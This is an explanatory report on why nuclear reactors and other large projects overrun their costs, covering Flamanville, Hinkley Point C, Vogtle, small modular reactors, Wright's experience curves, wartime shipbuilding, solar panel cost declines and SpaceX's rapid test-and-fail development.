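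Flamanville's sevenfold increase is misleading because it compares a first estimate in older euros, without interest, with a figure of €23.7 billion in 2023 euros, which includes interest. The later figure comes from *La filière EPR* (2025), by France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes. In an earlier presentation, also called *La filière EPR* (2022), the auditor said that the construction cost had grown 3.3 times and the construction time 3.5 times. Olkiluoto's final cost is only an estimate, because the plant's French supplier never published a full account.

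Both Hinkley figures are in 2015 prices. The latest comes from EDF's February 2026 update, reported in Infobae's *EDF ganó un 26,6% menos en 2025 tras amortización* (2026). At today's prices the plant will cost almost £49 billion, according to the Financial Times' *EDF pushes back Hinkley Point C start-up by another year* (2026).

Flamanville reached full power in December 2025, but EDF planned to shut it again on 26 September 2026 for at least 350 days of repairs (Poirier 2026, *Après deux premières années chaotiques*).

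### Later plants that cost more than the first

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compared the costs of 107 American reactors, excluding interest. These "overnight costs" rose by 115 per cent each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

An average like this could hide falling costs within particular designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Costs had risen in all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

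One study compared 61 categories of cost for one type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. The reactor design was the same in both years. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, caused 72 per cent of the increase in cost. The materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself caused the rest.

These results do not prove that experience made American builders worse. Safety rules tightened as the country gained experience, and the two effects are hard to separate using one country's record. The plants were also not exact copies, because utilities hired different engineering firms to design the parts outside the reactor.

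In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler reported that reactor costs had risen even in France, where learning should have been easier because one state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. EDF had not published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler estimated how much of its yearly construction spending had gone to each reactor under way. By his estimates, the cost per kilowatt roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last four, after inflation.

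EDF's actual costs, which the Cour des comptes published in 2012, had risen less. In 2010 euros, the first plant, Fessenheim, cost about €1,070 per kilowatt. Chooz, the first plant with the newest design, cost €2,060, and Civaux, the second, cost €1,370, a third less. Repeating a design therefore appears to have saved money, while introducing a new one raised costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel that found the same pattern in France and the United States.

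### The dispute over other countries

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all ever built. They found that the steep American rise was unusual. Costs rose more gently or stayed level in several other countries, and fell in South Korea.

Two groups of critics replied in 2017. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight costs exclude interest, which grows when construction is delayed. If a company spends its budget evenly and borrows at 7 per cent a year, interest adds about 19 per cent to the cost when construction takes five years and about 73 per cent when it takes fifteen. The three also doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and had no independent audit. Alexander Gilbert, Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues likewise argued that leaving out interest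 and overruns understated the financial risk.

Lovering and colleagues answered that interest rates vary between countries and decades, so overnight costs are better for comparing construction. They are probably right for judging whether builders are learning, though an investor needs the total cost, including interest. The lack of audited costs is a more serious weakness. Eash-Gates and colleagues also say that independently verified figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

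Construction dates are public, however, and they support the claim that South Korea built efficiently. A single utility ordered about a dozen reactors of one design, usually in pairs, and most took five to seven years to build. South Korea's later record is weaker. In 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for cables and other parts, and one reactor that started up in 2022 had taken ten years. Even so, South Korean companies built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which had never had a nuclear plant, in eight to nine years each.

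China has built more reactors than any other country this century. In 2025 Shangwei Liu, Gang He and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that Chinese construction costs had halved in the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. China also built the first reactor of its own Hualong One design in less than six years. That design grew out of French reactors that Chinese companies had already built many times.

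The best comparison is with the two EPRs that China built at Taishan. They too ran late and over budget, by five years and 60 per cent according to the Cour des comptes, but the first took nine years to build, compared with seventeen for Flamanville. Low Chinese wages can explain a low cost, but not a shorter construction time. Taishan's builders had the advantage of starting after Olkiluoto and Flamanville, with a workforce that had been building other reactors without a break.

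### What raised the costs

New rules are especially expensive when regulators impose them after construction has begun. In the United States, workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as regulators demanded more checks and records. EDF says British rules required 7,000 changes to the EPR at Hinkley, adding 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. EDF could have found most of these changes before construction by completing the British version of the design.

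Unfinished designs had a similar effect at Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Vogtle, where construction began before engineers had completed the detailed drawings. Engineering work at Flamanville took about 22 million hours, compared with an original estimate of 5 million.

The industry also loses skills during long gaps between projects. France did not start building any reactors between 1991 and 2007. The Cour des comptes says the industry underestimated the difficulty of Flamanville, overestimated its own abilities and had lost its culture of quality. EDF had to repair faulty welds in the main steam pipes, including some that were hard to reach inside the walls of the reactor building. The reactor vessel's lid, which a French forge made in 2006, contained too much carbon in places. Révolution Énergétique's *L’EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d’exploitation* (2026) reports that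 the regulator let the reactor start on condition that EDF replaced the lid at the first full inspection. In Finland, the regulator found in 2006 that Olkiluoto's supplier had chosen subcontractors with no nuclear experience and had not properly explained the safety requirements to them.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an abandoned AP1000 project in South Carolina, installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Lost time may be one reason, since earlier interviews found that skilled workers at American nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, the work areas were crowded, or another crew was in the way. The AP1000's factory-made modules were supposed to avoid many of these problems, but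 workers still had to weld, pipe and wire them on site.

Unexpected physical problems were less important. The Cour des comptes lists worn fuel assemblies at Taishan, faster corrosion than expected in some fuel cladding, and a valve part at Olkiluoto that broke from stress corrosion. The first Taishan reactor ran poorly for three years, possibly because of a design fault at the bottom of the reactor vessel. In China's first AP1000s, problems with the large sealed coolant pumps delayed start-up. Longer tests of full-size pumps and fuel might have revealed some of these problems, but none of the problems can explain Flamanville's twelve-year delay.

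### How an overrun divides among the parties

One company's mistake can raise another company's costs. If a designer sends a factory the wrong drawing, the factory has to wait for a new one and the builders have to wait for the part. The owner pays for everyone's time and for extra interest on its loans.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled how such costs spread. They used two 1987 cost estimates for a 1,144-megawatt American reactor. The well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Including interest, the difference was $1.31 billion, which they divided in two ways.

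| Cause | Share of overrun | Party that caused it | Share of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% | Designers and managers | 40.6% |
| Low productivity | 30.1% | Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| Interest | 18.2% | Regulator | 22.2% |
| Late supplies | 4.0% | Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. Forsyth and colleagues chose the skill levels of the designers and subcontractors, and took the productivity figure from Vogtle. Lowering the subcontractors' skill from medium-high to medium raised the subcontractors' share to 38 per cent.

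The model also attributes all rework due to unfinished design to the regulator, because American rules often changed during construction in the 1970s and 1980s. At Olkiluoto or Vogtle, the designers would be responsible for much of this rework. Attributing it all to them would raise their share to about 58 per cent and cut the regulator's to about 5 per cent. The model is therefore more useful for tracing how costs spread than for assigning responsibility at a particular plant.

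The contract determines who pays for delays. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier loses money when someone else causes a delay, and may sue to recover it. In the model, subcontractors lose about $61 million from such delays. At Vogtle, the owners and contractors were in an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals in 2012, before anyone had poured the first nuclear-grade concrete. A contract that pays all costs plus a percentage avoids many of these disputes, but gives contractors little reason to save money.

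Forsyth and colleagues recommend that owners supervise the work closely or put more of it inside one organisation. They cite an American government study in which plants cost 35 per cent less when the owner managed construction itself. Those owners may have been more capable to begin with, so managing construction themselves may not explain the whole difference.

### What a better reactor design could save

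The two estimates in Forsyth's model are for similar reactors in the same country and year, but the typical project costs 74 per cent more than the well-run one before interest. Most of that difference must come from something other than the reactor's basic design.

Better design work could still prevent some of the overrun. In the model, designers' errors account for about 20 per cent of it, and rework from unfinished design for another 17 per cent. Complete, error-free drawings would therefore remove between 20 and 37 per cent of the overrun, depending on how much of the unfinished design was due to unforeseeable new rules. They would also save some interest and waiting time.

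A different design could also make the plant cheaper even when construction goes well. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. In the AP1000, air flows between a steel vessel and a separate concrete shield to cool the reactor in an emergency without pumps, which makes the reactor safer and simpler to operate. But the two layers no longer support each other, so both have to be thicker, and the steel is five times thicker than in the 1987 design. The added thickness was the largest cause of the building's cost increase between 1987 and 2017.

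Automated construction would cut the cost of a reactor's containment building by an estimated 34 per cent, and stronger steel and concrete would cut it by 37 per cent. With either change, the building would still cost more than it did in 1976. Structures and other civil works make up 30 to 50 per cent of a plant's cost, so similar savings on all of them would reduce the plant's total cost by roughly 10 to 18 per cent.

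Their account of the causes is less clear. They attribute about 30 per cent of the building's cost increase to research and development, which includes design changes, and about 70 per cent to problems on site. But they also say that four fifths of the increase came after 1987, when the thicker design was the main cause. The 30 per cent figure probably covers only the years before 1987, so design may have mattered more overall than that figure suggests.

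Design also affects indirect costs, because a plant with fewer safety-related parts needs fewer inspections and supervisors. But even with a better design, a project would still need trained welders, settled contracts and tools delivered to the right crew.

### Copies of the recent designs

The second reactor of a recent design seems easier to build than the first. American officials have said that Vogtle 4 cost 20 to 30 per cent less than Vogtle 3, and EDF says that work on Hinkley's second reactor is going faster than on the first.

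Britain's next plant, Sizewell C, will be a larger test. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) says the design is 85 per cent the same as Hinkley's and puts the cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *Government adopts novel finance structure for Sizewell C* gives a baseline of £38.2 billion. These figures are 3 to 22 per cent below Hinkley's £49 billion, although the price years may differ. The Committee notes that nobody has yet built a comparable plant on time and on budget.

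France has chosen to revise the EPR instead of copying it, and EDF plans to build six reactors of a simplified version, the EPR2. *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the programme's estimated cost rose 41 per cent, from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, before main construction had begun. The new estimate is €84 billion in 2025 prices. An increase at this stage is less harmful than one during construction, because EDF can still change the drawings cheaply. In 2025, the Cour des comptes recommended that EDF delay its final investment decision until the financing was secure and the detailed design was far enough advanced.

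### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor typically produces up to about 300 megawatts, a quarter or less of the output of a large one. Its makers hope to build much of it in factories and to repeat the design many times. However, if cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6, a reactor a quarter of the size costs 74 per cent more per kilowatt. Factory work and repetition would have to cut that cost per kilowatt by 43 per cent to match the large reactor.

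Early small-reactor projects have also faced long construction times and rising costs. Russia and China already run small reactors, as Michigan Public's *Small modular reactors, big dreams* (2026) notes, but Russia's floating plant and China's gas-cooled one each took more than ten years to build. In 2023, a group of US utilities cancelled a plant with six small reactors after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion.

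The most closely watched Western project is at Darlington in Canada, where Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first of four BWRX-300 reactors. On 10 November 2026 OPG said the first reactor would miss its October 2030 start date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). OPG blamed the delay and overrun on unfinished engineering for the first-of-a-kind design, which had affected construction and suppliers. The reactor's maker, GE Vernova Hitachi, said procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. OPG expects to largely complete a new cost and schedule assessment by mid-2027.

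Even before this overrun, the first reactor was expensive. Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova’s Ontario Nuclear Plant Is Facing Delays And Rising Costs* puts its cost at more than US$14,000 per kilowatt, excluding the systems it will share with the other three. Vogtle cost about US$15,700 per kilowatt, including interest. OPG's C$20.9 billion budget for all four reactors assumed that each of the later three would cost about 28 per cent less than the first. Nobody can check that assumption until OPG has built at least two reactors.

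OPG's trouble probably isn't due to general incompetence, because it has just renovated four large reactors at the neighbouring Darlington plant. *OPG Reports 2025 Financial Results* (2026) says that the last of them was due back in service more than four months early, and that the project should finish about C$150 million below its C$12.8 billion budget. The renovation took just over nine years, and its crews did similar work on each reactor in turn. OPG had run the reactors for decades, and had practised the hardest tasks on a full-size mock-up before starting.

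## How much does cost fall as more units are built?

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found similar falls in the cost of many other products, but not in the cost of most Western reactors. Economists call the relation between unit cost and the total number of units built an experience curve.

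### Wright's formula

An experience curve has the form

cost of unit *x* = cost of the first unit × *x*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent. Some engineers apply the formula to the average cost of all units so far, and others to the cost of the latest unit. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the average approaches about one and a half times the cost of the latest unit as more units are built.

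At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a company has to double its cumulative output about 3.1 times to halve its unit cost, bringing output to nearly nine times its present total. At 5 per cent, it needs about 13.5 doublings, or nearly 12,000 times the present total. The table shows the cost of later units as a share of the first unit's cost.

| Learning rate | 10th unit | 100th unit | 1,000th unit | Millionth unit |
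|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 71% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 48% | 23% | 11% | 1% |

Makers of small products also double their cumulative output more times. A factory that makes a million panels does so almost twenty times, while a company that builds sixteen large plants does so four times. The cost per kilowatt of a quarter-size reactor has to fall by 43 per cent to match that of a large one. This would take about six reactors at a 20 per cent learning rate, but about 2,000 at 5 per cent.

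Planners often have to guess the learning rate. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies Wright's formula to fusion power plants. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so anyone who uses the method has to take the rate from other products.

### Measured learning rates

McDonald and Schrattenholzer (2001) estimated learning rates from 26 energy technology data sets. The median was a little under 20 per cent, close to what an earlier survey had found for manufacturing companies, but low rates were more common among the energy technologies. In 2015 Edward Rubin, Inês Azevedo and colleagues reviewed studies of electricity generation and found these rates:

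| Technology | Range of learning rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10 to 47% | 23% |
| Gas turbines | 10 to 22% | 15% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | −11 to 34% | 14% |
| Onshore wind | −11 to 32% | 12% |
| Biomass power | 0 to 24% | 11% |
| Coal plants | 5.6 to 12% | 8.3% |
| Hydropower | one estimate | 1.4% |
| Nuclear | negative to 6% | none given |

The ranges are so wide that the averages are poor forecasts for any one project. Some of the spread comes from differences in the data. Many studies use prices because companies rarely publish their costs, and prices can rise while costs fall if the makers face little competition. Studies also cover different countries and decades.

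Some products show no lasting fall in cost. In 2022 Rupert Way, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared long records of energy prices. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they had more than a century earlier, even though companies had extracted enormous quantities since then. By contrast, solar panels, wind power and batteries had become cheaper by roughly 10 per cent a year for several decades.

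### Small standard products and large site-built ones

In 2020 Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt proposed that two features of a technology largely determine how fast it becomes cheaper. One is the complexity of its design, meaning how many parts it has and how much they affect each other. The other is how much its builders have to adapt each unit to a customer or site.

Solar panels are simple and standard, so a factory can use an improvement in every later panel, and it learns within days whether the change worked. A nuclear plant is complex, and its builders have to adapt it to local ground, rules and suppliers. An improvement at one site may not suit the next, and years can pass before anyone tries it again. Wind turbines are between the two, because factories make standard machines but developers have to design each wind farm for its site.

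Other comparisons broadly support this account. Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues reported in 2020 that energy technologies with small units tended to have higher learning rates than those with large ones. However, an earlier review by Rubin, Azevedo, Jaramillo and colleagues, *Modeling Technology Learning for Electricity Supply Technologies*, found no clear link between learning rates and technology type, except that fossil-fuel plants had lower and less variable rates. Management also matters. During the Second World War, the rate of improvement differed more between American shipyards than between types of ship built in the same yard.

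### Failed technologies are missing from the data

Researchers can calculate a learning rate only for a technology with enough completed units to show a trend. Range Fuels built one plant and Southern Company built two gasifiers at Kemper, so neither technology has a learning rate. Raízen built several cellulosic ethanol plants, and their cost per litre of capacity barely fell, but compilations of learning rates rarely include such short records.

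This omission makes learning look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of all new processes become 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling and the other half never become cheaper. If companies abandon the second group after one or two plants, the published average will be 20 per cent, although a company starting a new process should expect an average of 10 per cent.

*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that, in one broader set of company data, a large share of the estimates showed efficiency falling as cumulative output grew. The data did not adjust for quality, so some of those companies may have been making better products at a higher cost.

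### Does building more units make them cheaper?

Wright did not claim that experience caused the whole fall in cost. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Wright's explanations included more skilful workers, fewer design changes, set-up costs spread over more aircraft, and tools that let less skilled people do the work. Larger orders can bring some of these savings without any learning.

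Lower costs can also cause higher output. Suppose an industry learns nothing from production, but outside research cuts its costs by 3 per cent a year. Its sales would grow by 5 per cent a year at a constant price, plus 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. If price falls in line with cost, sales grow by about 9.5 per cent a year, and cumulative output eventually doubles every seven years or so. Costs fall by about 20 per cent over the same period, so a researcher who plotted cost against cumulative output would find a learning rate of about 20 per cent, even though production did nothing to reduce costs.

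Time is hard to separate from experience for a similar reason. When output grows by a steady percentage each year, so does cumulative output, and cost then tracks time about as closely as it tracks experience. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond used a model in which cost tends to fall by a constant percentage a year, with a different rate for each of 53 technologies. The model gave a good estimate of how wrong a forecast was likely to be. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's formula forecast best, but a formula based on time alone was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's formula.

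Either formula may forecast costs well enough if output keeps growing as before. But a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it needs to know which formula describes why costs fall.

### What wartime factories show

The Second World War offers a better test, because the American government ordered weapons mainly according to military need and changed its orders abruptly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used three sets of wartime records to separate the effect of experience from a steady trend over time. The learning rates below follow from its results.

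| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 products or factories | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the outside trend mattered about equally. Their result is most robust for labour hours. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when they gave each branch of the military its own trend, although the uncertainty was large.

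The time trend is also hard to interpret. For labour hours, it is a fall of about 23 per cent a year, much faster than ordinary industrial progress. Some of that fall probably came from machinery that factories bought to fill the war orders. If so, high demand reduced labour hours both by leading factories to buy equipment and by giving workers experience.

Evidence from individual factories conflicts. Ford's monthly output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed to build each car kept falling. This suggests that experience mattered more than the rate of production.

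In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina studied the Boeing factory in Seattle that made the B-17 bomber. The first five aircraft of the mass-produced version took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. A simple experience curve gives a learning rate of 28 per cent. However, the hours per aircraft rose to 21,357 by December, after Boeing had cut production, so the scale of production seems to have mattered more than cumulative output. The price the government paid for a B-17 fell by only 40 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for labour hours, because materials made up much of the cost.

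The most famous example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship of which sixteen American yards built 2,580. At the Calship yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days, and the 336th and last took about 475,000 hours and 48 days. Labour hours fell at a learning rate of about 14 per cent.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used the Calship yard's records to find causes of faster work other than learning. Calship started its first ship while the yard was still under construction, and the first two spending approvals covered only about a third of the eventual investment in the yard. Later money bought larger cranes, more welding equipment and more space for making sections of ships before final assembly. Faster work also reduced quality, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures.

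Thompson concluded that, after accounting for these causes, learning explained almost none of the improvement at Calship. The version published in 2001 was more cautious, but according to Lafond and colleagues it still attributed most of the improvement to equipment. Calship could have had much of this improvement from its first ship if it had finished and equipped the yard before starting. It began early because the country needed ships quickly, and this made the early ships expensive.

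### Why solar panels became cheaper

Solar panels have one of the steepest and longest experience curves. Their price fell by about 21.5 per cent for each doubling of output between 1970 and 2012. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, by Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, expresses the cost of a panel as a formula and calculates how much each variable contributed to the fall. The variables include the panel's efficiency, the amount and price of silicon, the share of cells that work, and the size of the factory.

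Raising a solar panel's efficiency spreads its cost over more watts. If a square metre of panel costs $100 and converts 10 per cent of full sunlight (1,000 watts) into electricity, it costs $1 a watt. At the same price and 15 per cent efficiency, it costs 67 cents a watt. Gains in efficiency accounted for almost 30 per cent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001.

Kavlak and colleagues also estimated what caused these variables to change. Research by governments and companies was the largest cause overall, and larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing, or improvements that come directly from production, accounted for less than a tenth of the fall in cost. MIT News gives the example of factories that learned to produce fewer defective cells.

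Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, similarly attributes 10 of 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency to government and university research programmes, which had no large-scale production to learn from. Selling more panels still helped indirectly by funding company research and justifying larger factories.

*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that an experience curve based only on output counts cost reductions from research as the effect of experience. In *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves* (2007), Jamasb estimated the two effects separately for a range of electricity technologies and generally found that costs responded more to research than to production.

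### Improvement as a random search

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical explanation of why costs follow Wright's formula and why some products improve faster than others. Their model treats a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

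1. Pick a component at random.
2. Give that component, and every component that depends on it, a new random cost.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of the group falls, and otherwise discard it.

If a single component's cost can be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a random change will lower it equals its current cost. Half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred succeeds when it is 0.01. Each success cuts the cost by half on average. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), so halving it takes about as many more attempts as the company has already made.

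Linked components are much harder to improve than independent ones. Suppose each component has already fallen to a tenth of its maximum cost. A random change to one independent component has a 1 in 10 chance of reducing its cost. If three components have to change together, the chance that their total cost falls is about 1 in 220. With ten, it is about 1 in 3.6 million.

In the long run, cost is proportional to *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), where *t* is the number of attempts at improvement, *d* is the number of components that change together, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve one component. The table assumes that *γ* is 1 and that each unit built adds the same number of attempts.

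| Components that change together | Learning rate | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The total number of components does not affect the long-run learning rate, so a product with thousands of components can improve quickly if engineers can change each one separately. When components differ in how many others they affect, the hardest one to improve eventually makes up most of the cost, and the cost then falls in rare, large steps.

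If the model is right, the cost of chemical plants should fall slowly as more are built, because recycle loops and shared steam systems link their process steps. At Kemper, for example, a change to the syngas coolers could have affected the coal dryers and the gas cleaning. The model would also explain Malhotra and Schmidt's finding that the costs of complex technologies fall slowly as more units are built.

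McNerney and colleagues tested their formula against computer simulations of the same model, not against the histories of real products. They suggest comparing the learning rates of real technologies with diagrams showing which parts affect which others. This would be difficult because *γ* and the number of improvements engineers have tried are both hard to measure.

### What a better designer could have known at the start

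Real engineers do not search at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who uses science and experience of earlier designs should do better. A designer with an accurate simulation could also make many of the attempts before building anything.

Suppose three components change together, and the designer makes 1,000 attempts in the simulation. The first real unit would then cost about a tenth as much as one built without any search. Halving that cost would take another 7,000 attempts, so the cost would fall very slowly during production. The learning rate can therefore be low because the first design was already good, or high because it was poor.

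The simulation helps only with effects it predicts correctly. Nobody has measured what share of past learning a designer could have replaced with simulation, but the examples above suggest that the share varies with the cause.

Some of the savings did not depend on learning anything new. Calship's managers already knew that a finished yard with large cranes would build ships faster. Solar companies could have built larger factories earlier if they had been sure of selling the panels. A better designer would not have removed either the unfinished yard or the uncertain demand as an obstacle, although a process that was certain to work might have made investors more willing to pay for a large first factory.

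Engineers can often get new information from research, without mass production. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated that a simple solar cell could convert at most about 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity. Researchers still needed decades of laboratory experiments to find materials and treatments that came close to that limit.

Some chemical companies have learned in a similar way. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of one speciality chemicals maker, where costs fell most consistently as output rose for products whose manufacturing process the company had chosen to research. Higher output made the research worth paying for. The company could have done some of it before opening a plant, but would have risked the money on products that might not sell.

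Practice is harder to replace, although much of what workers learn also goes into a plant's tools and procedures. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied a car factory during the launch of new models. The second shift of workers made far fewer defects when it started than the first shift had, because the factory had already corrected many of its tools and procedures. A designer could have prevented some of those defects by checking that parts fitted together and that tools could reach where they were needed. Others, such as those caused by a batch of slightly misshapen parts, would have appeared only when people began to assemble real cars.

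Companies can also lose what they have learned. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard) found that an aircraft maker's costs did not fall steadily with cumulative output, because its experience lost value over time. Written procedures and better tools can preserve some knowledge when workers leave, but a company that builds one large plant every ten years may still have to retrain much of its workforce each time.

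## When does rapid building and testing work better than long design?

Some companies build cheap prototypes early and learn from their failures, instead of perfecting a design before they build anything. Engineers call this hardware-rich development. The rocket company SpaceX is the best-known user, and follows roughly these steps:

1. Build a cheap version that is just good enough to test the main uncertainty.
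2. Fit it with sensors and cameras, so that engineers can tell what broke and in what order.
3. Run it until it fails or completes the test.
4. Change the design to remove the cause of the failure.
5. Repeat with the next version, which the factory may already have started.

*Tradeoffs Between Risk and Learning*, an undated essay, describes a "51% rule" at SpaceX, under which engineers test an idea once they are 51 per cent confident in it. More analysis would raise their confidence, but it takes time and is worth doing only if a failed test would be expensive or dangerous.

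### SpaceX's rockets

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights, between March 2006 and August 2008. It reached orbit on the fourth, eight weeks after the third failure, and again on the fifth and last. The whole programme cost about $90 million.

The three failures had different causes. On the first flight, a nut corroded by sea air let fuel leak and catch fire. On the second, liquid sloshing in a tank made the upper stage lose control. SpaceX had known about that risk and judged it small. On the third, the lower stage hit the upper stage after they separated, because a new engine kept producing thrust briefly after shutdown. The leftover pressure in the engine was lower than air pressure at ground level, so it had barely registered on the test stand, but it produced thrust in near-vacuum. An engineer could have calculated this in advance, but only if they had thought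 to check for it. SpaceX lengthened the delay before separation, and the next flight worked.

SpaceX learned to land the boosters (lower stages) of its larger Falcon 9 on flights that customers had already paid for. Without a landing attempt, each booster would have fallen into the sea, so a failed landing cost little extra. Two boosters crashed onto a floating platform in early 2015, and one landed safely on the ground that December. Falcon 9 flew 165 times in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*. SpaceX claims that over 99 per cent of its Falcon missions succeed (Fortune, 2026).

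Starship, which SpaceX wants to make fully reusable, has been much harder. It flew fifteen times between April 2023 and November 2026, about once every three months.

| Version | Years | Flights | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023–24 | 6 | The first two |
| 2 | 2025 | 5 | The first three |
| 3 | 2026 | 4 | None |

This common way of counting is generous, since the successes include a flight on which SpaceX lost both stages during their return. Starship first reached orbit and released working satellites in September 2026. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught an upper stage with the arms of its launch tower for the first time, but lost the booster. In late 2024 a SpaceX manager had hoped to catch an upper stage within about six months.

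When a test fails early, problems that would appear later in the test can go undiscovered. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, considers a reusable heat shield the hardest part of Starship, according to *SpaceX launches Starship megarocket on successful test flight* (Cardenas and Donaldson, 2025). The shield is needed at the end of a flight. All three failures in 2025 came before that point, so SpaceX went nine months without testing the shield on a controlled return.

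By early 2026 SpaceX had spent over $15 billion on Starship, compared with about $400 million to develop Falcon 9, according to Reuters' *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Little of the $15 billion went on lost rockets. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* puts the cost of building one at about $90 million, so the eleven flown by then cost at most about $1 billion. In 2025 SpaceX spent $3 billion on the programme and flew five times, or $600 million per flight. Most of the money evidently went on staff, factories, launch sites and the next version, so a delay between tests costs more than losing a rocket.

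### Rockets with few test flights

NASA's Space Launch System flew only once without a crew, in November 2022, before it carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Both flights succeeded. However, NASA had tested the rocket heavily on the ground, including an eight-minute firing of its whole main stage, and had taken the engines and the basic booster design from the Space Shuttle. In process-plant terms, the rocket had few new steps. It still cost about $24 billion by the end of 2022, first flew almost six years late, and cannot be reused.

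The Soviet N1 moon rocket had neither thorough ground tests nor frequent flights. Its first stage had 30 engines, and its builders had no stand to fire them together, so the engines first ran as a group in flight. Each engine could fire only once, so the builders tested a sample from each batch and installed the rest untested. All four launches between February 1969 and November 1972 failed. One rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, and the next did not fly for almost two years. The government cancelled the programme in 1974, when a rocket with improved engines was nearly ready.

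The same design bureau had succeeded with rapid flight tests before. Its R-7 missile failed on its first two launches in 1957, succeeded on its third, and put the first satellite into orbit less than five months after its first flight. The N1 was far larger, and its launches were on average fifteen months apart. NASA chose to find such faults on the ground by firing the stages of its own moon rocket, the Saturn V, on test stands before they flew. The Saturn V reached orbit on all thirteen launches.

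### A simple model of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. A company always needs one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it ends up back where it started. The expected number of attempts, *N*, is therefore

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*

If each attempt costs *C*, the expected total is *C*/*p*. The table compares an invented prototype with an invented plant.

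| | Prototype | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $60 million | $3 billion |
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected attempts | 5 | 2 |
| Expected cost | $300 million | $6 billion |
| Expected time, at 3 months or 5 years per attempt | 15 months | 10 years |
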